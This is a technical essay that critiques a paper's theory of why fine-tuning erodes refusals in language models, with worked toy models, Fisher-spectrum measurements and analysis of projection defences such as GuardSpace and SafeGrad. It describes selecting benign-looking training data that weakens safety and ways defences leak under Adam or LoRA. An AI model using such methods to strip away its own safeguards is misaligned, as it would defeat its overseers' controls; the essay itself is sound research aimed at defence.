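Springer and colleagues prove that if the geometry is flat and an update with n entries points in a random direction, a subspace of d dimensions contains, on average, a share d/n of the update's squared length. The squares of the entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and in a random direction no entry tends to be larger than another, so each square averages 1/n. The chance that the actual share differs from d/n by more than a fraction ε of d/n is at most 2e^(−cε²d), where c is a constant, so for large d the share is almost always close to the average.

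With d = 4,096 and n = 3 billion, the share is about 1.4 in a million. If 4,096 eigenvalues equalled 100 and the rest were zero, a step of length 1 inside the sensitivity subspace would raise the loss by 50, and a random step of the same length would raise it by about 0.00007.

More generally, the expected degradation from a random step is η²/2 times the average of all of F's eigenvalues, small and large. Springer and colleagues also bound the degradation for almost all random steps, but that bound requires the eigenvalues outside the subspace to be negligible, as they note in their proof.

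Experiments bear out the prediction for random directions. The control by Nikkumbh and colleagues, in which random changes barely moved the share of flagged answers, is one case. Another is the safety basin, which comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, sampled random changes to Qwen2.5-7B with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. They could conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of such directions leave the model's safety score unchanged. (The score counts whole answers as safe or unsafe. The probabilities behind those answers shift smoothly, so S rises even where the score doesn't move.)

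Chen and colleagues then rescaled the weight changes from real fine-tuning to the same length as the random ones. The model lost its abilities sooner along the direction of Alpaca training than along random directions. Refusals collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful answers, but the model kept its maths, coding and general knowledge.

Real updates differ from random ones because gradients come from the model's own computations. Each token contributes δxᵀ to a layer's gradient, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient at its output. The dot product of two tokens' contributions is therefore (δ·δ′)(x·x′), so a harmless example and a harmful one have overlapping gradients whenever both their inputs and their output gradients overlap. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between task and safety gradients on harmless data, which is about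 60 times the typical cosine of 0.0003 between two random directions in ten million dimensions.

Springer and colleagues attribute the failure of the random model mainly to its assumption that F is fixed. The drift they cite can't establish this, because the model also assumes random updates, and drift would occur even with a fixed F if the task gradient overlapped modestly with the sensitivity subspace. They therefore need a separate argument for cases where that overlap starts close to zero. They offer curvature coupling, the bending of the training path towards the sensitivity subspace, as that argument.

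### How few are the large eigenvalues?

For a model with 3 billion weights, F would have 9 billion billion entries. Springer and colleagues instead treated each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. They computed these gradients on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails and found that the eigenvalues fell off sharply in every type of matrix.

Part of this result follows from how the estimate is made. If each completion contributes one gradient, the estimate is a sum of 100 rank-one matrices, so its rank can't exceed 100. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues must then be zero for any model. Springer and colleagues also prove that F has low rank if the output gradients lie in a small subspace, but their bound is much looser. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and output gradients confined to ten dimensions, the bound allows F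 to have a rank of up to 40,960.

The decline among the first 100 eigenvalues is more informative. If the gradients were 100 random vectors of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue would be less than twice the smallest nonzero one. A steep decline means the gradients share directions, or a few completions have much larger gradients than the others.

A comparison with another task controls for the cap on rank. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 questions from SciQ, a set of science questions. They measured both on a chat model before giving it any extra safety training:

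| Measure | Safety | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue's share of the top 64 | 49% | 27% |
| Five largest eigenvalues' share of the top 64 | 66% | 52% |
| Estimated rank | 8 | 11 |

The cap is the same in both columns, so it can't explain the difference, but the wording of the answers might. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and refusals tend to resemble one another more than answers to science questions do. Pairing varied harmless questions with one stock reply would test this. The table also shows that a projector blocking five directions would still leave a third of the measured sensitivity in place.

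*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) reports that 32 eigenvectors account for over 85% of the total in most blocks of the model. Its matrix comes from mini-batch gradients, so the number of gradients again limits the matrix's rank.

Meterez and colleagues found a long tail of eigenvalues when they used a much larger sample, 10 million tokens, to estimate the spectrum of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for this kind of loss. In the tail, the eigenvalue at rank i fell roughly as 1/i^0.96. At that rate, the eigenvalues from rank 1 million to 10 million add up to slightly more than those from 100,000 to 1 million. They used ordinary text and a small model, so the safety Fisher matrix may look different. But 100 gradients could not reveal such a tail if it existed, and a projector that blocked a few thousand directions would leave nearly all of it unblocked.

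The theory and the measurements also use different matrices. The formula for F uses answers drawn from the model, but both Springer and colleagues and Guo, Chen and colleagues used answers from a dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that, despite its name, this matrix is not an estimate of F. The two agree if the model's probabilities match those of the process that produced the answers, which Springer and colleagues' idealised assumption requires. Kunstner and colleagues think such a match is unlikely in practice.

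In the one-weight model that refuses 99% of the time, the gradient is 0.01 for a refusal and −0.99 for complying. Refusals alone give an empirical value of 0.0001. The true value is 0.0099, and 99% of that comes from the rare compliant answer. With more weights, an estimate from refusals alone can get the directions wrong as well as the size. If the model could comply in two different ways, the gradient for a refusal would give only their combined effect, not the two directions.

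### Which defences need the assumption?

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is a defence that relies on flat geometry almost directly. It computes an empirical Fisher matrix for the LoRA weights from 500 examples, keeps the eigenvectors that account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and reduces the task gradient's component along them. It removes that component entirely in layers whose eigenvalues add up to 2 or more, and in other layers it keeps more of the component the smaller the sum is. It recomputes the directions after each new domain, such as medicine or law, but holds them fixed while the model trains on each domain.

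In LoRA, B often starts at zero. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the model, so the initial Fisher matrix shows no sensitivity to A. Once B is nonzero, changing A affects the model's answers. The sensitivity to A therefore changes as soon as training begins, even if the model responds regularly to changes in the product BA.

Defences that project a layer's inputs start from a different equation, ΔW·X = 0, which contains neither a gradient nor F. Besides GuardSpace, this group includes the method in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026). It builds a projector once from the inputs to a feed-forward matrix in each layer and multiplies every update to that matrix by it. The assumptions of the main types compare as follows:

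| What the update must avoid | Example | Must steps be short? | Must the sensitive directions stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded layer inputs, exactly | GuardSpace, as its equations define it | No | No |
| Only the strongest recorded layer inputs | AlphaEdit | No, but the total change must stay small | No |
| The current safety gradient | SafeGrad | Yes | No, it recomputes the gradient at every step |
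| Gradients stored before training | Orthogonal gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| Leading Fisher eigenvectors | SafeAnchor at full strength, within one domain | Yes | Yes |

All five need a representative sample and few enough protected directions to leave room for learning. If there are too many, an exact input projector would stop the adapter from learning, while a Fisher projector that keeps only the leading eigenvectors would leave some sensitive directions unprotected. The table excludes Safe LoRA and AsFT because they rely on the alignment direction instead of measuring sensitivity.

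Springer and colleagues cite the GuardSpace paper by Zhang and colleagues as work that assumes a flat local geometry. That description is wrong for the recorded inputs, because an exact projector in every trained layer keeps their contribution to S at zero, including the higher-order terms that the quadratic leaves out. For a harmful prompt outside the sample, the contribution is generally not zero, and its size depends on the real model's curvature.

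## How can curvature turn a harmless-looking update into a harmful one?

Fine-tuning can start at right angles to every direction that affects refusals and still weaken refusals, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature coupling bends the training path towards the sensitivity subspace. They give three conditions under which the safety loss should grow with the fourth power of training time, and describe the resulting drift as inevitable. A model with two weights shows that this mechanism can work, but whether it explains drift in real models depends on the strength of the coupling, which Springer and colleagues assumed and did not measure.

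### A path that bends

Call the two weights f and s. The task mainly needs f to grow, and refusals depend only on s. Let the safety loss be 50s², and let the task loss be

−f + 0.2fs

Training starts at (0, 0). The slope of the task loss is −1 + 0.2s along f and 0.2f along s, so the gradient at the origin is (−1, 0) and the first step doesn't change s. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step moves the weights to (0.1, 0). The slope along s is now 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the second step moves the weights to (0.2, −0.002). The slope along s gets steeper as f grows.

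If the steps become infinitely small, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow. Time t on this path corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For this example the path has an exact formula, f = 5 sinh(0.2t) and s = 5 − 5 cosh(0.2t), which gives these values:

| Time t | f | s | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.025 | −0.50 | 0.03 |
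| 1 | 1.01 | −0.100 | −1.03 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.05 | −0.405 | −2.22 | 8.2 |

Between t = 1 and t = 2, f doubles, s grows about fourfold and the safety loss grows about sixteenfold. Someone who checked only the first step would have found no conflict between the task and safety.

Training moves s because, once f is positive, lowering s also lowers the task loss. At t = 2, the term 0.2fs accounts for only 0.17 of the 2.22 fall in task loss, but the movement in s has raised the safety loss from zero to 8.2.

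The curvature that causes this comes from the product fs in the task loss. The safety loss is exactly quadratic and never changes, so the flat-geometry assumption holds exactly, yet the model still drifts. Springer and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier analyses to a sensitivity subspace that moves during training, but their main theorem uses the initial subspace.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

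For a model with many weights, let g be the gradient of the task loss at the start of fine-tuning, and let P be the projector onto the sensitivity subspace. The matrix ∇g contains the rate at which each entry of g changes with each weight. F is the Fisher matrix for the safety prompts, and F^½ is its square root, which scales each eigenvector of F by the square root of its eigenvalue. The quadratic approximation to the safety loss is ½‖F^½Δθ‖².

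Springer and colleagues say that a model satisfies the Alignment Instability Condition if it has all of these properties:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the task gradient has almost no component in the sensitivity subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move along the gradient, the gradient turns towards the sensitivity subspace at a rate of at least γ, so ‖F^½P∇g g‖ ≥ γ.

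In the two-weight example, ∇g has zeros on its diagonal and 0.2 in both off-diagonal entries, so ∇g g = (0, −0.2). F has an eigenvalue of 100 along s, since ½ × 100s² = 50s², and F^½ multiplies the s component by 10. The coupling strength γ is then 10 × 0.2 = 2.

The next step is to work out where the path goes. Under gradient flow the weights have velocity −g. As they move, this velocity changes at a rate of ∇g g, which acts as an acceleration. A falling object with acceleration a covers a distance of ½at², and the same reasoning gives

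θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)∇g g + terms of order t³

where θ* is the starting point. To find the part of this movement that matters for safety, Springer and colleagues multiply both sides by F^½P. Initial orthogonality makes the contribution from −tg small, and curvature coupling puts a minimum on the contribution from the acceleration:

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − √λ₁·εt − terms of order t³

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. (The theorem in the main text omits √λ₁, but the proof includes it.) Drift into the sensitivity subspace therefore grows as t². The safety loss is about half the square of the drift, so it is about γ²t⁴/8. For the two-weight example, this is 0.5t⁴, which gives 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2, close to the exact values in the table.

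If the task gradient has a component along sensitive directions at the start, the drift grows in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case because it needs no curvature in the task loss. Doubling the training time then multiplies the safety loss by four instead of sixteen, so the two cases could be distinguished by a few measurements early in training.

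The argument is strong because no term in an ordinary fine-tuning loss discourages the path from turning towards the sensitivity subspace, and a coupling of exactly zero would be a coincidence. Comparing the task and safety gradients before training can't reveal the problem, because both the initial overlap and the predicted first-order harm are zero. The argument would also explain why a model can seem stable for a while and then lose its refusals quickly. Springer and colleagues suggest that these apparently sudden failures follow a smooth t⁴ curve.

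Some doubts about whether F has low rank don't undermine the lower bound either. The bound counts only the harm from movement inside the sensitivity subspace, and in the quadratic approximation, movement outside it can't cancel that harm. If F had a long tail of smaller eigenvalues, like the one Meterez and colleagues found for ordinary text, the tail could only add to the total harm.

### Gaps in the proof

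The largest gap is that Springer and colleagues assume the coupling strength γ is large enough to matter, without deriving it from the structure of language models or any property of the training data. If the coefficient in the example were 0.002 instead of 0.2, the model would still drift, but the safety loss at t = 2 would be about 0.0008 instead of 8.2, which is too small to notice.

Their own theorem about random updates makes this assumption harder to justify. A direction unrelated to safety lies almost entirely outside a small sensitivity subspace, and this applies to the acceleration ∇g g as much as to the gradient g. A large γ therefore requires the acceleration to be related to safety in some particular way. A task's gradient can avoid the sensitive directions while its acceleration does not, as the two-weight example shows, but Springer and colleagues give no reason to expect this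 in language models beyond the general point that the models' geometry is curved.

"Inevitable" is thus a conditional claim, which holds only for models and tasks that satisfy the Alignment Instability Condition. A later abstract, with Springer among its authors, uses more careful language. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, describe the three properties as sufficient for degradation and write that static first-order protection "can fail". (The listing pairs this abstract with a title about adversarial attacks, apparently by mistake.)

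Even with the condition in place, the derivation of the t⁴ law is incomplete. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³, and the length of the whole update, ‖Δθ‖, grows in proportion to t. The lower bound on the safety loss is therefore

γ²t⁴/8 − (a constant) × t³

For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴. If the constant is 1 and γ is 2, then at t = 0.1 the predicted harm is 0.00005 and the possible error is 0.001, twenty times as large. The bound is positive only when t exceeds 2, where the expansion behind it may no longer be accurate.

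In the situation the theorem describes, most of the update lies in directions that seem harmless, and only a small part, of order t², lies in the sensitivity subspace. The error term depends on the whole update, so it can outweigh the effect of the small part that does the damage. The two-weight example has no error term because its safety loss is exactly quadratic, so it avoids this problem. Fixing the problem for other models requires a stronger condition than initial orthogonality as Springer and colleagues define it.

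A nonzero initial overlap causes a similar difficulty. If ε is 0.01 in the example, the bound on the drift is t² − 0.1t, ignoring the t³ terms, and it is negative until t reaches 0.1. Springer and colleagues state the t⁴ law for all times up to some limit t₀, but their proof covers only times when the quadratic term dominates. They don't estimate t₀ for any model, so the law doesn't predict how many training steps it should take for drift to appear.

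The formula also differs between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, but the proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴. The appendix is right, because the definition of γ already includes F^½ and an extra λ counts the sensitivity twice. If the safety loss in the example doubled to 100s², the true harm along the same path and γ² would both double, but λγ² would quadruple. This mistake doesn't affect the power of t, but it would distort comparisons of risk between models.

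Another appendix deals with a sensitivity subspace that rotates as the weights change. Springer and colleagues bound the rotation by assuming that F changes smoothly, and they find that the rotation subtracts a term ρt² from the lower bound on the drift. This term has the same power of t as the coupling term, (γ/2)t², and can cancel it completely, although they describe the effect as a correction to the constant and to lower-order terms. Their result requires γ > ρ, but the bound they derive is positive only if γ > 2ρ. The value of ρ is large when F changes quickly or when the smallest eigenvalue inside the subspace is close to the largest one outside it.

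This problem doesn't undermine the theorem for a fixed subspace, which measures harm with the Fisher matrix at the starting point. But it means that no step in the proof shows a moving geometry making drift worse. Rotation appears only as something that could weaken the bound.

Finally, the theorem describes gradient flow on the full training loss, without any projection. Real fine-tuning uses small batches, whose gradients differ from the average, and usually an Adam-family optimiser. Adam's rescaling can break orthogonality, as it can in SafeGrad, so a step could enter the sensitivity subspace at the start of training even without curvature coupling.

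### Seven datasets and an overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Each model then answered 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5:

| Training data | LoRA, Qwen | LoRA, LLaMA | Full, Qwen | Full, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
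| None (original model) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.51 |

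Earlier researchers had selected the Alpaca examples by matching gradients, to find ordinary-looking data that would weaken safety. Springer and colleagues call these examples, along with the financial and medical advice, "seemingly benign". That label fits the Alpaca examples better than the other two datasets, which teach a model to give bad advice.

LoRA training on a hundred maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63. LLaMA's score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either maths problems or dialogue summaries. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but these two LLaMA runs contradict that. The learning rate for Qwen was twice that for LLaMA, so the difference between the models may partly reflect the training settings.

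In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA on ordinary harmless data as a control. Its harmfulness did not increase, going from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale of 1 to 5. Cao and colleagues' training on Alpaca badly weakened the same model's refusals, so the model can show a great deal of drift or none, depending on the data, the training method and how the result is measured.

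To test their geometric explanation, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. They took the change in each weight matrix, compressed it with the random projection they had used for the Fisher matrix, and combined the two:

overlap score = δᵀFδ

where δ is the compressed weight change. Apart from the compression and the factor of ½, this is the quadratic formula for the safety loss. F stays fixed at its value before fine-tuning, so the score tests the flat approximation that the rest of the paper criticises.

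With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets. Harmful examples and bad advice scored high, and the three benign datasets scored clearly lower. This is evidence for the flat approximation, at least for ranking updates by how dangerous they are.

The exception was the set of selected Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning on them raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but their overlap scores weren't clearly different from those of the benign datasets. Of all the data in the experiment, these examples best match the case the theory is meant to explain, in which fine-tuning on everyday instructions turns out to be harmful. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of topics in Alpaca could explain the unclear overlap scores.

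Noise is a plausible explanation. Compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers typically changes the cosine between them by about 1/64, or 0.016, nearly as much as the 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found on harmless data. The noise also grows with the length of the update. Even without noise, doubling an update's length in the same direction quadruples the score. A dataset could therefore score high because it moved the weights further. Comparing each update with random changes of the same length, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did for refusals, would separate the effect of direction from that of length.

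Under LoRA, the overlap score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest this may be because LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable. They also suggest that LoRA strengthens curvature coupling, so predicting the harm requires second-order information about the task loss.

The second suggestion doesn't fit how the score is calculated. Curvature coupling affects where the training path goes, but the score uses the weight change at the end of the path, after any bending. In the two-weight example, the same formula gives 16.4 at t = 2, exactly twice the safety loss, even though the path bent throughout. If the score misses harm in a LoRA model, either the measurement is too noisy or the fixed quadratic doesn't describe the safety loss well at that distance. The LoRA result is therefore some evidence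 against the flat approximation, but little evidence about coupling.

Springer and colleagues propose using the score to assess risk before anyone observes a safety failure, with only the training data and the Fisher matrix. But calculating it also requires the weight change, so a developer has to finish the fine-tuning first. The score could still be useful as a check before release.

None of these experiments measured γ or tracked the safety loss over time to look for t⁴ growth, and none included a projection defence. Springer and colleagues say that the curvature calculation takes too much computation. That is true of the whole matrix ∇g, but the coupling condition needs only the product ∇g g, which a researcher can estimate by moving the weights a tiny distance h along g, computing the gradient again and dividing the change by h. In the two-weight example, the gradient goes from (−1,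 0) to (−1, −0.2h), which gives the correct answer of (0, −0.2). The researcher could then apply the compression and Fisher matrix used for the overlap score, with the same problem of noise.

### Measured training paths

Other researchers have tracked models during fine-tuning, but none measured movement into the Fisher sensitivity subspace. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They also fine-tuned the original model on harmful data and used the resulting weight changes as "danger directions". At each step of the harmless training, they measured how far the weights had moved along these directions.

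Under the t² law, drift should begin slowly and speed up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found instead that the weights moved quickly along the danger directions early in training, from 0 to 6.0 on their measure, and then more slowly. Their safety score, which comes from a reward model and is higher for safer answers, fell only from 5.0 to 4.0 during the fast phase, then dropped below 1.0 during the slower phase.

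Fast movement from the start suggests that the first updates already overlapped with the danger directions. A bending path isn't needed to explain the late collapse in safety either. The model may tolerate some movement and fail only when it moves further, as in the earlier one-weight example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and connect it with the safety basin.

The directions in the experiment are differences between models, not eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix, so the results can't refute the t² law. A falling learning rate could also have slowed the later drift. But the results do show that a delayed loss of safety is weak evidence for curvature coupling, since the delay can occur even when movement in a harmful direction is fastest at the start.

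Springer and colleagues cite work in which refusals fell sharply within five gradient steps, which raises the same doubt. A t⁴ curve starts out flatter than a t² curve, so first-order overlap could explain such an early fall at least as easily as curvature could.

Guo and colleagues chose harmless training examples that conflicted least with safety gradients, but more than 52% of attacks on the fine-tuned models still succeeded. Low first-order conflict was evidently not enough to keep those models safe. This result gives more support to the idea that curvature can turn the training path toward harm, although curvature coupling is only one possible reason for it.

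The other result comes from *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), which compares changes in a model's activations with a "reversion direction" that points back towards behaviour learned in an earlier and larger phase of training. The cosine between the change in activations and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the reversion direction lowered harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance, so the direction seems to matter for safety.

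The path turned further towards a harmful direction as training went on, as Springer and colleagues would expect. But the cosine was already 0.43 after one update, so the path was far from orthogonal to that direction. If the weights behave like the activations, much of the drift in this experiment is the simpler case, where harmful movement begins with the first step.

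## Does the curvature argument defeat a projector applied at every step?

Springer and colleagues' theorem does not defeat a projector applied at every step, because it describes training that follows the raw task gradient. A fixed projector blocks the bending the theorem relies on. It can still fail if the model's outputs curve as the weights move along directions that looked safe at the start. Ordinary coding choices, such as projecting before Adam rescales the step, can also let harmful movement through.

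### What the theorem assumes about training

In the theorem, the weights move with velocity −g, where g is the task gradient. A trainer who projects every step gives them a different velocity, −(I − P)g, where P is the projector onto the sensitivity subspace measured before training. No single step then has a component in that subspace, so no sum of steps has one either:

P(θ(t) − θ*) = 0 for every t

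This holds for any learning rate, for noisy batches and for any curvature of the task loss, as long as P stays fixed and acts on the step that actually changes the weights.

The earlier two-weight example had a task loss of −f + 0.2fs and a safety loss of 50s². A fixed projector removes all movement along s, so the slope along f stays at −1 and f grows steadily. At t = 2, the projected model has a task loss of −2.00 and a safety loss of zero, while unconstrained training reached a task loss of −2.22 and a safety loss of 8.2. The weights are still coupled, but with the projector the coupling reduces progress on the task by about a tenth and doesn't harm safety.

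The same thing happens with many weights. On the projected path, the acceleration is (I − P)∇g(I − P)g, which has no component in the sensitivity subspace. The coupling strength γ is therefore zero, so the Alignment Instability Condition fails and the quartic law does not apply.

Springer and colleagues nevertheless write that "unless projections are continuously updated", curvature coupling inevitably bends the path back into sensitive regions, and they call null-space projection "temporary protection". They treat initial orthogonality as a description of projection methods and cite GuardSpace as an example. This seems to be a mistake, because initial orthogonality concerns only the first gradient, while GuardSpace's projector acts throughout training. Initial orthogonality would describe a defence that picks training examples whose gradients don't conflict with safety and then trains normally.

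Their remark about an evolving subspace is a stronger objection. P blocks the directions that were sensitive at the start, but others may become sensitive later. On a projected path, only the rotation term, ρt², remains from the bound in their appendix, and it becomes an upper bound, so movement into the rotated subspace is at most of order t². This doesn't rule out harm, but it doesn't show that any occurs.

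### When the harm begins

Suppose a projector keeps the first movement of the weights in the null space of the Fisher matrix. Along that direction, the squared slope of log p(y|x), averaged over the protected prompts and the model's own answers, is zero, so every slope in the average must be zero. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the average includes every answer. To first order, then, the movement doesn't change the log-probability of any answer to a protected prompt.

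Let v be the velocity of the weights at the start and a their acceleration. After a short time t the weights have moved by tv + ½t²a, and

change in log p(y|x) = ½t² [a·∇log p + vᵀ(∇²log p)v] + terms of order t³

The part containing *a* comes from the bending of the path. The part containing ∇²log p, the matrix of second derivatives of log p, comes from the curvature of the model's outputs and would remain even if the path were straight.

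To get the KL divergence, write the change as ct², where c differs from answer to answer. The new probabilities still add up to 1, so the average of e^(ct²) over the original model's answers must be 1. Expanding the exponential shows that the average change in log-probability is −½t⁴ times the average of c². The KL divergence is minus that average change:

S = ½t⁴ × (average of c²) + terms of order t⁵

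There is no t² or t³ term, so starting exactly in the null space closes the t³ gap in Springer and colleagues' proof.

The t² term disappears only if the starting direction has exactly zero sensitivity, though, and their conditions allow a little. If the weights move at speed 1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01, the harm from that direction is 0.005t². A curvature effect of 0.5t⁴ is smaller than this until t = 0.1 and larger afterwards. A projector built from refusals alone can also miss first-order changes in the probabilities of compliant answers, so the harm may again grow as t² at first.

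If P covers every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, projection removes the bending term completely, because the acceleration stays in the null space too. But projection does not affect the output term, vᵀ(∇²log p)v. The harm can therefore still grow as t⁴ under a perfect fixed projector, even if the task loss has no curvature.

The two terms can also have opposite signs and cancel. In that case, a projector that removes only one of them makes the model less safe.

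### A safe region that curves

Take the safety loss

S = 50(s − 0.1f²)²

This is the exact KL divergence for a model whose answer is normally distributed with mean 10(s − 0.1f²) and variance 1. At the starting point, (0, 0), the Fisher matrix is 100 along s and zero along f, as in the earlier example. But the safe weights now form the parabola s = 0.1f² instead of a straight line.

A fixed projector holds s at zero, as intended, but the model still drifts. The safety loss is 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 when f reaches 1, and 8 when f reaches 2.

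Whether training without the projector would have been better depends on the task. The table gives the safety loss at t = 1 for three task losses:

| Task loss | Unconstrained training | Fixed projector |
|---|---|---|
| −f + 0.2fs | 2.03 | 0.5 |
| −f | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −f − 0.2fs | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

With the task loss in the top row, the training path bends away from the parabola, and the projector prevents three-quarters of the harm. In the bottom row, the path would happen to bend along the parabola, but the projector stops it from doing so. There is no particular reason to expect a real task to follow the safe region this closely, so cases like the bottom row are probably rare, but this one shows that projecting can be less safe than not projecting.

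The bottom row is also a counterexample to the quartic law as Springer and colleagues state it in their main text. The sensitivity has rank one, the first gradient is orthogonal to it, and γ is 2, so the Alignment Instability Condition holds, but the safety loss grows as t⁸ rather than t⁴. The counterexample does not apply to the version in their appendix on rotation, which requires γ to exceed ρ, because their formula gives a ρ of about 4 here.

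Tracking would help with this kind of curvature. At any point, the sensitive direction is (−0.2f, 1), so by f = 1 it has turned about 11 degrees from where it started. Suppose the trainer re-estimates it at regular intervals and moves at right angles to the latest estimate:

| Growth in f between estimates | s when f = 1 | Safety loss when f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No re-estimation | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
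| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.00005 |

Re-estimating the projector ten times as often cuts the loss by a factor of 100. The loss never reaches zero, because each step follows a straight line and the parabola curves away from that line.

To remove the remaining error, the trainer has to move the weights back onto the safe region after each step. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (Helcig and Alistarh, 2026) does this for a different problem, choosing how heavily to compress each part of a language model under a fixed total size. Its method projects the gradient, takes an Adam step and then searches for the small correction that restores the size limit. On artificial allocation problems, it met the limit to within 0.00000001, while methods that penalised violations missed it by about 0.1.

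That correction takes little computation because a simple formula gives the total size and the designers know a direction that always increases it. Nobody has such a formula for a model's answers to several hundred harmful prompts. SafeGrad uses a rough substitute, adding a step down the gradient of the safety loss. At (1, 0.09) in the example, that gradient is (0.2, −1), so a step against it raises s and moves the weights back towards the parabola.

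GuardSpace, as its equations define it, avoids the problem differently, through an algebraic identity that keeps log p constant on the recorded inputs. Both terms in the calculation are therefore zero. Zhang and colleagues understate this when they describe the projector as "limiting first-order effects" on harmful inputs.

GuardSpace can use only flat parts of the safe region. The parabola contains no straight line, so a projector that required exact invariance along whole lines would leave the two-weight model unable to move. A real layer has far more than two weights, and some flat directions may remain. On prompts outside the sample, or with a threshold that keeps directions with small nonzero eigenvalues, the outputs can change and their curvature matters again.

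### How an implementation can undo the projection

The result P(θ(t) − θ*) = 0 applies to the change in the weights, so Adam's rescaling can break it if the trainer projects only the gradient, as in SafeGrad. For example, on the first step Adam turns every nonzero entry of the projected gradient into about 1 or −1, and the resulting update may no longer satisfy the constraint.

Suppose the sensitive direction is (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (2, −1), so their dot product is zero. Adam turns the gradient into (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 2) is −1, so about 32% of the step's length lies along the sensitive direction. This error doesn't come from curvature, and a smaller learning rate leaves the percentage unchanged.

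*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this share, which it calls leakage, for a method that tries to reduce needless refusals without disturbing necessary ones. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured something similar in trained models. Its method, GRASP, projects one unwanted direction out of the gradient for each LoRA-adapted matrix before the AdamW step. Across 196 matrices, the component of the final weight change along the removed direction was at most 6.1% of the change's total length.

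Under a quadratic safety loss, harm depends on the square of the share of the update that leaks, so a 6.1% leak would do about 0.4% of the harm of an equally long update entirely along the removed direction. This suggests that leakage is often tolerable, but GRASP is indirect evidence because it removes misleading patterns in the training data rather than threats to refusals. A safety projector may also block hundreds of directions, each with its own leak.

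Projecting the step after Adam computes it, as Adam-NSCL does, restores orthogonality. In the example, (1, −1) becomes (1.2, −0.6), which is parallel to (2, −1). But projecting only after Adam can produce a step that raises the task loss. With a task gradient of (1, 3), Adam's step is along (−1, −1). Removing the component along (1, 2) leaves a step along (−2, 1), which raises the task loss because its dot product with the gradient is positive. Projecting both before and after Adam avoids this on the first step.

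AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, separately from the gradient. If a trainer projects only the gradient, this shrinkage can still move the weights along a sensitive direction.

Tracking adds another problem. Adam averages recent gradients into a momentum, and the older gradients may point along directions that have since become sensitive. In the parabola example, the allowed direction was (1, 0) at the start and is (1, 0.2) at f = 1, so momentum from early steps now points off the parabola. Helcig and Alistarh project the momentum again after every step for this reason. They still need their correction at the end, because Adam's rescaling can turn the step away from the allowed direction even when the momentum lies along it.

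### Why LoRA needs its own care

LoRA changes a layer's weights by the product BA, but the optimiser updates B and A separately. If they change by dB and dA, the product changes by

B·dA + dB·A + dB·dA

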